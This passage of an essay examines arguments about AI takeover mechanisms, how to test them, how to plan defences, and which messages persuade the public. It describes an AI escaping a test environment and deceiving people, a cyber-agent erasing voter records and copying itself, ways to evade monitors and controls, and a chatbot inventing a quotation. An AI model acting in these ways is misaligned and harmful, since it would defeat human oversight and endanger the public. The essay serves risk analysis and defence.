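With an 11 per cent success rate, an AI almost certainly couldn't get every design right without testing, but it might succeed with a laboratory. Suppose a machine needs ten new proteins, each of which has to bind something, and each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of working. With one design for each part, the chance that all ten work is about one in four billion. If the AI orders 40 designs for each part and tests them separately, it has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that works for every part. That would take 400 designs, not many more than OpenAI tested.

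This makes the objection about trial and error look weaker in one way, because a single large batch can replace many rounds of experiments. But somebody still has to run the tests and send back the results, and binding a target is far simpler than assembling a factory. The ten proteins would also have to work together, which might take further batches.

In a post about laboratory research, OpenAI wrote that AI's progress had been most visible in fields such as mathematics, where people can check ideas without physical experiments, and that most advances in biology depend on laboratory testing. OpenAI has also begun to automate that testing. Its *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an autonomous laboratory, built with Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT‑5 proposed experiments and learned from the results.

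Automation reduces the number of people an AI would have to persuade, but experiments still take time. According to Scientific American, one automated system needed two months and more than 36,000 tests to cut the cost of making one protein by about 40 per cent from an earlier benchmark.

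## Can the unpredictability argument be tested, or used to plan a defence?

titotal could investigate diamondoid bacteria because Yudkowsky had described them. Nobody can investigate a route that an advocate hasn't named, so some critics complain that the unpredictable-opponent argument protects the case for catastrophe from criticism.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, had a similar problem when writing about pandemics. Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, think an engineered disease could end humanity. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) says he struggled to get them to describe the threat, and he ended up collecting experts' reasons for doubting that it was very large. He later told Pierson and Gibert, in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that people had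 refused him details because the information was too dangerous to share, and that he got no answer when he asked one senior figure why they didn't tell the CIA.

There can be good reasons for keeping quiet about pathogens, but a critic is still left with nothing to examine.

Thorstad also complains that the threat keeps changing. By his account, Yudkowsky once feared that self-copying nanobots would kill everyone, and founded what is now MIRI to build an AI that could prevent it. Later Yudkowsky decided that the AI would kill everyone. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Jacob Haimes, Thorstad described a similar shift over the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI's intelligence will grow faster and faster until it far exceeds ours. When he criticized it, some people replied that they had only meant that AI would keep improving. In the same way, an advocate could first predict that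 everyone will fall over dead in the same second, then respond to criticism by claiming only that we would lose somehow.

### Regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad calls the general pattern "regression to the inscrutable", meaning that effective altruists put more and more of their confidence in the risks that science is least able to assess. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war all sounded as if they might drive humanity extinct, but each looked much less likely to do so once people had studied it. Even disease is confirmed to have wiped out only one mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. The worry then moved to future AI and biotechnology, about which there is much less evidence.

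Pierson and Gibert suggested that this might be reasonable, because if you have ruled out the risks you can study, any remaining risk has to come from the ones you can't. Thorstad agreed, but he thought the total risk estimate should shrink, since the failure of the plausible stories should also lower your estimate for the stories that nobody has been able to check.

Gibert compared this to a puzzle about an author who believes every sentence in her book but also expects it to contain a mistake. Thorstad replied that it depends on what you know. If you know that one of 50 sentences is false, and the first 49 turn out to be true, you should suspect the last one. If you don't know of any mistake, 49 true sentences are a reason to trust the fiftieth.

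The same goes for takeover mechanisms. Finding that nanotechnology wouldn't work should make you expect some other route if you already had good evidence that a superintelligence would win, and a little less worried if you didn't.

Ben Garfinkel had noticed the same pattern in 2022 but thought it could be rational. In his Effective Altruism Forum post *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, he imagines hearing about a new threat plausible enough to be given a 10 per cent chance of being a major risk. If you could study it properly, you would have about a 90 per cent chance of ending up less worried. You would therefore stop worrying about most of the risks you can study, but still give a 10 per cent chance to each one you can't.

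He compares this to choosing between two slot machines whose payouts you can't see. Each has a 10 per cent chance of always paying and otherwise never pays. One has a model number, so you ring the manufacturer and learn that it is almost certainly worthless. The other has no markings. The unmarked machine is now the better choice, though it too is probably worthless.

Garfinkel and Thorstad differ mainly on whether the first machine is evidence about the second. Suppose you don't know how often risks that alarm you at first turn out to be real. You think 19 per cent and 1 per cent are equally likely, so you give each new scare a 10 per cent chance of being real. You then study five scares and find that none is. The chance that the higher rate is correct falls from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent, and your estimate for a sixth scare, which you can't study, falls from 10 per cent to about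 6 per cent. On these invented numbers, Thorstad is right that the estimate should drop, and Garfinkel is right that the unstudied risk should still worry you most.

Two of Garfinkel's readers challenged his argument. One thought 10 per cent was far too high for a risk that merely sounds plausible, and that 2 per cent was more realistic. Another said that with enough slot machines, you would eventually find one that clearly pays. Garfinkel replied that his argument works only if there are few serious candidates, which he thought was true of risks to human survival.

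It is less obviously true of takeover mechanisms. Advocates usually say that a superintelligence would have many ways to win. If so, some of them ought to be easy for people to study, and it is a little awkward that the famous ones have so many problems. Advocates can answer that the most convincing routes may be too dangerous to publish, or that people are bad at thinking of them. Both answers are plausible, but a critic cannot check either.

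### Unfalsifiable stories

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making unfalsifiable claims, meaning claims that no observation could show to be wrong. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and wrote the essay in reply to critics who say their work will destroy the world. They focused on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it was the closest they could find to a standard statement of the critics' case.

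Barnett and colleagues mainly criticise the book's theory of motives, which holds that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with alien goals. They think a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals should predict something about the AIs we already have. If it makes predictions only about superintelligences, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for evidence from a real hostile superintelligence, which they admit would be unreasonable.

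Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of friendly goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could doubt anybody's friendly behaviour in this way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone, but you would eat the cookies unless you had specific evidence of a plan to murder.

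This argument is about goals and has little to do with takeover mechanisms. You could accept all of it and still believe that a superintelligence with hostile goals would win.

The essay comes closest to the subject when it discusses an AI's power. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after, and they think engineers will have only one try at getting the goals right. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They think AIs will spend some time at that level, while people notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to hostile dragons that, however slowly they grew up, would eventually "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow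 growth would help.

If there is a period like that, people could use it both to fix AIs' goals and to find out how well a moderately powerful AI does when somebody is trying to stop it.

One reader of the essay reasonably objected that some dangers might not appear until AIs are very capable, so it is silly to dismiss an argument about the future for lack of data. But the argument still needs true premises, and people can check some of those now.

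### What would count as a test?

A prediction about who will win can be wrong even if it doesn't predict any moves. If you had bet on Stockfish against titotal when he had an extra queen, on the grounds that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent, you would usually have lost. You would also have lost by betting on KataGo against Kellin Pelrine, even though the starting position gave Pelrine no advantage.

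To test the argument, you have to measure ability by something other than winning conflicts, such as performance in science and programming, and then see whether it predicts who wins them. If "more capable" just means "more likely to win", then the more capable side wins by definition, and no result could count against the claim. A defender would make this mistake by saying that KataGo wasn't really the better player if Pelrine could beat it nine times in ten. Some people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of situations, which comes close to the same mistake.

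One could test the unpredictability argument with exercises. Defenders would build a copy of a power company's network, list every way they could think of to break into it, and block them all. AIs of increasing general ability would then attack it 100 times each, while referees recorded which attacks worked and whether the defenders had listed the routes they used.

If the unpredictable-opponent argument is right, more capable AIs should win more often, and more of their wins should come from routes that weren't on the list. Results of 20, 45 and 70 wins for three successive generations of AI would support it. Results of 20, 38 and 40 wins, despite similar gains in ability each time, would be evidence against it, at least for this kind of conflict, because something other than skill would seem to be limiting the AIs. The organizers could also vary how much time, money and access the attackers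 started with, as chess players do when they give odds.

Other observations could count against the argument without any special exercise:

- AIs become far better than people at most mental work but no better at persuading them or forecasting what they will do.
- AIs that run laboratories need as many rounds of experiments as human scientists do.
- AIs keep escaping from their developers, but people shut them down just as quickly when the AIs are more capable.

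Real incidents may provide evidence about the last of these. Just Security, a law and policy site, mentions a case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and warns that the stakes could be much higher if a rogue agent had been assigned to attack real targets. A single escape is poor evidence about takeover, since getting out of a test environment falls far short of holding on to power. A record of many escapes would be more informative, especially if it included how long each agent stayed free.

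None of this would test the final claim, that a superintelligence would beat humanity. A failed attempt by a superintelligence would be strong evidence against the claim, but people might not survive a successful one to record the result. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. As Kraus describes it, they think trusting the tests would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it had worked on Earth. He objects that they never make clear why the two sets of conditions should differ so sharply.

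Even if they are right, reassuring results should lower their confidence somewhat. Engineers do learn about spacecraft by testing them on Earth. If an advocate treats every success by an AI as support but dismisses every failure because the AI wasn't a superintelligence, no evidence could count against the advocate's claim.

Sceptics' views can be just as hard to test. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive and do no harm may make the same predictions as an advocate for every year until it arrives. A sceptic who thinks that slow experiments will protect us should be able to say what an automated laboratory would have to achieve to change his mind.

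### Planning for a named threat

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that researchers who warn about losing control of AI mostly show that a catastrophe is conceivable, which doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A government might conclude that it can wait for clearer signs.

They offer a specific threat instead, a military AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks on its own. In their example, a government tells the AI to disrupt another country's election. It finds the electoral commission's computers, looks for weaknesses, writes software to exploit them, and gets access to the server that holds the list of voters. It learns from stolen documents that the commission prints the list a week before polling day, so it wipes the server and the backups eight days before the election.

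An election official could use this story to plan precautions, such as printing the list a fortnight earlier or keeping an offline copy. The general claim that "the AI would find a way to disrupt the election" doesn't suggest either precaution.

In Dubber and Lazar's worst case, the state loses control of the agent, which copies itself and spreads pieces of its model over many machines in different countries, so that destroying some of them doesn't stop the rest. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and they thought the hardest part would be getting it to plan a whole operation reliably. But they argued that this was much easier than building a superintelligence and would therefore happen first.

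Regulators also need something specific to ask about. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI include obligations for developers to assess and reduce threats from loss of control, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research. A developer can test whether a model can break into a server, copy itself, or talk an employee into giving it a password, but not whether it would win by some method nobody has thought of.

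The obvious reply is that an intelligent opponent will avoid whatever you have blocked, which is why Schneier dislikes planning for movie-plot threats. Thorstad's essay on pandemics cites an estimate that only about 80 per cent of orders to synthetic biology companies are screened for dangerous material. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would face screening about four times out of five, but one who first found out which suppliers don't screen would avoid it every time.

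Blocking some routes also achieves little if there are many of them. If there are ten routes to takeover, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of being workable, the chance that at least one works is about 97 per cent. Blocking five of them only lowers that to 83 per cent. A measure that stopped the AI half the time, whatever route it chose, would lower it from 97 per cent to about 49.

This assumes an AI that can find and use any route that works. An earlier, weaker AI might manage only the two easiest, and blocking those would stop it. Closing off the easy routes can also force an AI to use slower ones, which gives people more time to notice. Named mechanisms are therefore most useful for planning against AIs that aren't yet superintelligent, which will probably arrive first.

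Many measures fall somewhere between blocking one route and blocking all of them:

| Measure | What it could stop | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for DNA | Routes that need made-to-order biology | Use a supplier that doesn't screen, or avoid biology |
| Separate networks and manual controls for power and water | Cyberattacks that spread from one system to another | Persuade or bribe the operators |
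| Better security for a model's weights | Routes that begin with the AI stealing a copy of itself | Use the access people have already given it |
| Monitoring an AI's memories and messages | Plans that it has to write down | Think in a form the monitors can't read |
| A treaty against building superintelligence | All of them, if everyone complies | None, unless someone builds it in secret |

Dubber and Lazar recommend some measures that would work only against the threat they describe, such as luring the agent into a decoy network where defenders can study it. Their more general recommendations are that operators be able to run water and power systems by hand, and keep paper records and other backups that don't depend on a network. These would help after an attack by a superintelligence, a foreign army or a lone hacker, and perhaps after a bad storm. Security experts have recommended many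 of them for years, but operators have often put them off because of the cost. A frightening account of one takeover mechanism may persuade someone to pay for defences that also protect against other threats.

The treaty in the last row is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. It would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Since they think nobody can list the ways a superintelligence might win, it makes sense that they want to stop people from building one. But the treaty would also require the largest sacrifice of any measure in the table, because governments would have to give up something they badly want, and they would reasonably ask for strong evidence first. The unpredictable-opponent argument helps explain why a treaty might be necessary, but it may be harder to show that the danger is real without describing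 a mechanism.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive. They don't discuss how an AI would destroy humanity, and in a footnote they set aside the question of whether it would use weapons, a virus or gradual economic pressure.

They start from an argument with two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, at least one premise has to be false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

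- **Technical plateau.** The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable the AIs that would.

Each story suggests a different policy. People who expect a technical plateau don't need to do much. Those relying on a ban should be ready to use the public alarm after an AI accident to get one. Those who hope for alignment should look for ways to cooperate with AIs so that the AIs are content to live alongside us, and those who trust in oversight should work on preventing accidents and monitoring AIs. So people can plan a defence without choosing a takeover mechanism, though oversight will require details about what to monitor.

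The stories also give a way to estimate the risk, because humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island that two boat companies might visit, where your chances depend partly on how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first one doesn't. If each survival story has a 50 per cent chance of coming true when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. To get it below one in a thousand, you would need to give each story a chance of more than 82 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues think a sceptic would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk.

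The philosophers say openly that this moves the burden of proof. Critics can easily call a story of destruction speculative, but the philosophers think stories of survival may be just as speculative once spelled out.

This works well for exposing hidden assumptions. Many people who dismiss the risk have never decided whether they expect AI to stall, governments to ban it, or engineers to make it safe, and each of these expectations faces different objections.

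However, the list has no obvious place for the sceptics who have been most involved in the dispute about mechanisms. Such a sceptic might think that a superintelligence will exist, will be hostile, and will still lose, because factories and armies matter more than intelligence. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so by their definition this sceptic believes in a technical plateau, even though he may expect AI to get cleverer without limit. That label obscures his disagreement with the advocates, which is about whether superior intelligence would be enough to defeat humanity.

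Whether it is fair to ask sceptics for a survival story depends partly on how likely the danger seemed beforehand. Nobody has to explain how humanity will survive the loss of honeybees, one of Garfinkel's examples, because few people think it would kill us all. Garfinkel noticed that people worried about AI sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. He thinks this question assumes a high probability of disaster that evidence must lower, whereas he starts from a low probability and wants evidence to raise it. One of his readers thought 50 per cent might be a reasonable starting point for a technology more powerful than humans, and a survival story can't show which of them is right.

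A sceptic could also decline to name a mechanism, and say that eight billion resourceful people would find some way to survive, though he can't predict which. Advocates can hardly object, since they do the same. They can reply that we should trust the more capable side to find a way, and that the AI is more capable by assumption. He can then point out that people would start with nearly everything, so they are again arguing about what each side starts with.

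Whether someone should have to explain how people would survive a superintelligence also depends on what that person wants to do. A company that plans to build one would expose everyone else to the risk, so it seems fair to ask the company for an explanation. A critic who only doubts that catastrophe is nearly certain can fairly say that he doesn't know.

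## Which answer persuades people?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing a specific takeover mechanism with the chess argument. Researchers have tested many other messages about AI, and speakers have reported what seemed to work in their own conversations, but most of this evidence is only indirectly relevant to the comparison.

### Ten arguments and a control

The most relevant test is probably an informal poll of about 570 Americans, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Respondents first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each then read one of ten arguments for the risk, or a control, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

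About 500 people took part in the main round. A fifth of them raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it, and the rest kept it the same. Estimates averaged 24 per cent, and the ten real arguments raised them by about 1.3 percentage points.

Judging by their titles, none of the arguments was about chess or a particular takeover mechanism. The closest to the unpredictable-opponent argument was "competent non-aligned agents". AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* states in its version of that argument that AI systems will be highly competent "and so gain the power to achieve their goals", but does not explain how.

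It did less to raise estimates than "catastrophic tools", an argument about dangerous technologies. One AI Impacts reader thought that argument should have mentioned synthetic biology more explicitly. The difference is weak evidence for naming a mechanism, because only about 45 people read each argument. If a fifth of them raised their estimates, that would be nine people, and two or three more could have changed the order.

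As a control, the organizers argued that AI might threaten humanity because it might contribute a lot to music production. This argument was the third worst at raising estimates but was rated the third most compelling, so people's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

In a first round of 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the organizers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The sample is small, but the result should worry anyone who relies on a named mechanism, because critics will supply the counterarguments.

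### Concrete harms

Other tests suggest that people respond best to harms they can picture. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to learn which would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, behind those about weapons of mass destruction.

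The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, and that nobody has any experience of swarms of nanomachines. They admit they have no direct evidence that this explains reactions to AI. The result is also weak evidence about whether people believe a superintelligence would win, because someone could be sure that it would and still be more likely to sign a petition about jobs.

A larger study had similar results. According to Neuroscience News, 10,800 people in three experiments read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about its present effects on society, or about its benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that most people worried more about the immediate risks.

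*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study, led by Tabi Ward, of 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia. They read stories about AI harms such as deepfakes and biased facial recognition. Some people read about one victim, and others read statistics about the same problem. Every story raised concern, but those with a victim raised it significantly more. The most compelling one was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, though it was also the only one about an imaginary future event. This mildly supports naming a mechanism, since a speaker can include a victim in a story about a disease but not in a game of chess. One reader doubted that the finding applies to takeover, because very specific takeover stories seemed to him to backfire, but he had no data.

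Frightening people can also make a message less believable. For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna gave 1,200 Americans a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mixture, or none. Of those who read the fearful article, 9 per cent rated the risk at 7 out of 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, but readers found that article less credible. All three articles increased support for regulation, with no significant difference between them. Johanna tested only one article for each tone, so something other than tone might explain the differences. Johanna left the question of whether to use analogies or sample scenarios to later researchers.

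### Experts, a lecture and an escaped AI

One small experiment came closer to that choice. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned each of 111 AI experts one of four readings: a general argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario set in the near future, a warning about technology in general, or an ordinary news article about AI. Before and after reading, the experts said how much they agreed with nine statements, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

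Field found no clear effect. About 28 experts received each reading, so he could have missed a small or moderate effect. Also, neither of the first two readings was a pure example of a named mechanism or the chess argument.

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

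Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. But there was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and half of the roughly 180 people there are missing from the comparison. It is also impossible to tell which part of the hour changed people's minds.

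The most interesting evidence about examples comes from focus groups, but it is also some of the weakest. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. In July the message about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

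In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures. It had also rewritten other parts of the script, and the new version included an open admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

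A real incident has an advantage over both of Yudkowsky's answers, because a critic can't call it impossible. But the speaker still has to explain the steps from an escape to a takeover, or ask the listener to trust that the AI would find some.

### The missing experiment

To compare the two answers directly, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four texts of about the same length:

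- a named mechanism, such as a disease followed by robots that keep the AI's computers running;
- the chess argument;
- both;
- an article about something unrelated.

The researchers would ask everyone to suppose that a hostile superintelligence already exists, so that doubts about its goals don't affect the answers. They would then ask how likely it is to defeat humanity and, separately, how likely it is to use the method in the story. The second question would help identify readers who had mistaken an example for a forecast. The texts shouldn't include probabilities. In the AI Impacts poll, the least effective argument told people that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5 per cent, and one reader of the poll suspected that respondents had moved their answers towards that number.

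Half of each group would then read a rebuttal of one step, such as Lee's reasons for thinking that suitable robots are decades away. The other half would read an unrelated text, and everyone would answer again. For people who hadn't read the story, the rebuttal would have to start by summarizing the story.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers for the average probability that the AI wins:

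| First text | Before the rebuttal | After the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | 40% | 32% |
| Chess argument | 36% | 35% |
| Both | 42% | 39% |
| Unrelated article | 30% | 29% |

On these numbers, if a speaker can use only one answer, the better choice depends on how many listeners later hear the rebuttal. If a fraction r of them do, the average ends up at 40 − 8r with the mechanism and 36 − r with the chess argument. These are equal when r is 4/7, so the mechanism does better only if fewer than about 57 per cent of listeners hear the rebuttal.

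A large drop after the rebuttal could be reasonable, since the failure of one mechanism is some evidence against the others. The test would also be unfair if it rebutted only the mechanism and not the chess argument. Some readers should instead be told, as a rebuttal to the chess argument, that titotal usually beat Stockfish when he had an extra queen.

This would take many participants. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the effects to expect, although its experiments weren't about AI risk. Participants worked with an AI to write a story in which they experienced a policy failure, such as a long wait for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. Compared with people who read an expert's story, they felt closer to the issue by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person), but their support for science funding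 rose by only 0.16 standard deviations.

Researchers need about 610 people in each group, or roughly 2,450 across all four, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 between two groups. They need about four times as many to detect whether the rebuttal lowers one group's answers by 0.16 more than another's. They could use fewer people if they measured how much each person's answer changes.

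The same study gives a reason to ask about beliefs and policies separately. In its second experiment, about a cyberattack on satellites, the personal stories made people feel closer by 0.38 standard deviations, almost the same as before, but raised support for action by 0.54. Ashkinaze and colleagues generally found larger effects among people who knew less about the issue, as at Soares's lecture, so the researchers should also ask participants what they have already heard about AI risk.

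### What speakers have tried

Without such an experiment, speakers have had to rely on their own impressions. The forum commenter who had tried the pandemic story with the AI-controlled medicine thought listeners found it more convincing than nanotechnology and less like science fiction, but said he had told it to fewer than ten people. The story avoids arguments about chemistry and power stations, but it can lead people to imagine the AI's human workers rebelling.

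At TED, Yudkowsky gave the chess argument first and examples second. With this order, listeners hear in advance that an example is only one possibility, so refuting it shouldn't seem to refute the whole argument. But the order can also sound like stalling to someone who, like Anderson, has already granted that the AI's moves are unpredictable.

Some speakers limit their takeover examples to things people can already do, such as breaking into phones and electricity meters. Listeners can't call these impossible, but they may reply that people have survived plenty of cyberattacks.

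Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* extends this approach. The author assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that an AI can't improve itself very much, and that it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. Such an AI would still be fast, have an excellent memory and be able to make plans too complicated for people. If it thinks 100 times faster than a person, it can do a year's planning in less than four days. The author advises using only the premises the conclusion needs, and bringing in more speculative technology once the listener takes the risk seriously. He has compared people who won't read Drexler with people who dismiss homeopathy without studying its journals.

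This avoids titotal's objections to diamond and much of the argument about persuasion, but people might be able to beat such a limited AI. Nintil accepts this, and recommends making society harder to attack as well as working on AI's goals. The essay also assumes that somebody gave the AI the goal of making Earth uninhabitable, which keeps the discussion on whether it could succeed, but a listener may object that nobody would give it that goal.

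Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI could defeat all of us combined through numbers, even if no AI were more intelligent than people. If AI systems can do human work, they can earn money and use it to buy or rent computers for more copies, until there are billions. If 1,000 copies each earned enough every month to pay for one more, and the new copies did the same, there would be about a billion after 20 months.

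The objection that intelligence isn't power doesn't answer this argument, because a billion workers are powerful even if none of them is a genius. But a sceptic can ask where the AIs would find enough chips to run a billion copies, and why nobody would notice them buying so many. The copies would also have to cooperate, a problem titotal raised when Kokotajlo imagined a million superintelligences. Cooperation is no easier for AIs of ordinary ability.

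Another writer thought the nanotechnology story made people picture a brilliant, evil scientist, and proposed comparing AI to a forest fire. A fire burns whatever is hot enough, without hating the trees. An AI might likewise take every opportunity at once, hacking every vulnerable computer and bribing every corrupt politician. This comparison makes listeners less likely to ask why a machine would be so malicious, or to think that blocking one route would be enough.

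However, the comparison leaves out planning, which is what makes a superintelligence dangerous in the chess argument. Fires don't hide until they are ready, and fire brigades usually put them out. An AI that did everything at once would also give itself away, whereas everyone in Yudkowsky's story dies without knowing there was a fight. The writer thought the fire story taught people more, but conceded that the nanotechnology story was more probable. The fire story assumes the AI can do so many things.

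AI in Context, which makes videos for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold the story of Sable in a 40-minute video that also had to cover the book's main arguments. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the changes. Some simplified the story, such as dropping the later waves of the pandemic. Others made Sable more like today's AI. The book's Sable thinks in long lists of numbers and works as a single mind across 200,000 chips, while the video's Sable thinks in words and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context wanted to show that a takeover might not require a major breakthrough in how AI works, though it didn't consider the book's version unrealistic.

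These changes help answer James Ball's complaint about the gap between today's AI and Sable. They also make it easier to imagine catching Sable, because Kraus's idea of searching an AI's memories is much more practical if the AI thinks in words.

Most of the changes concern how Sable thinks, so objections to the disease or to what comes after it also apply to the video. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the makers' sources on how realistic the story is under seven headings, including resistance to shutdown and deceptive behaviour. One heading is about biological weapons, and none is about how an AI would keep its computers running without people.

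A speaker can also let the listener choose the subject. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, someone who has discussed AI with Uber drivers and politicians' staff recommends using a listener's questions to work out what they are missing, and telling them only that. A person who asks how software could affect the physical world would get an example, while one who proposes locking the laboratories might get the chess argument. This gives the listener fewer unnecessary claims to dispute, but the speaker has to know the answers.

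The same writer helped build a chatbot to have these conversations and found users' ratings encouraging, though they came only from people who chose to rate it. titotal tried the chatbot and found that it had invented a survey result and a quotation. Another reader asked whether the method would work equally well for false beliefs, such as that vaccines are dangerous. The writer said the method depended on being right, but was keeping the chatbot's instructions private in case somebody changed them to make the chatbot argue for anything.
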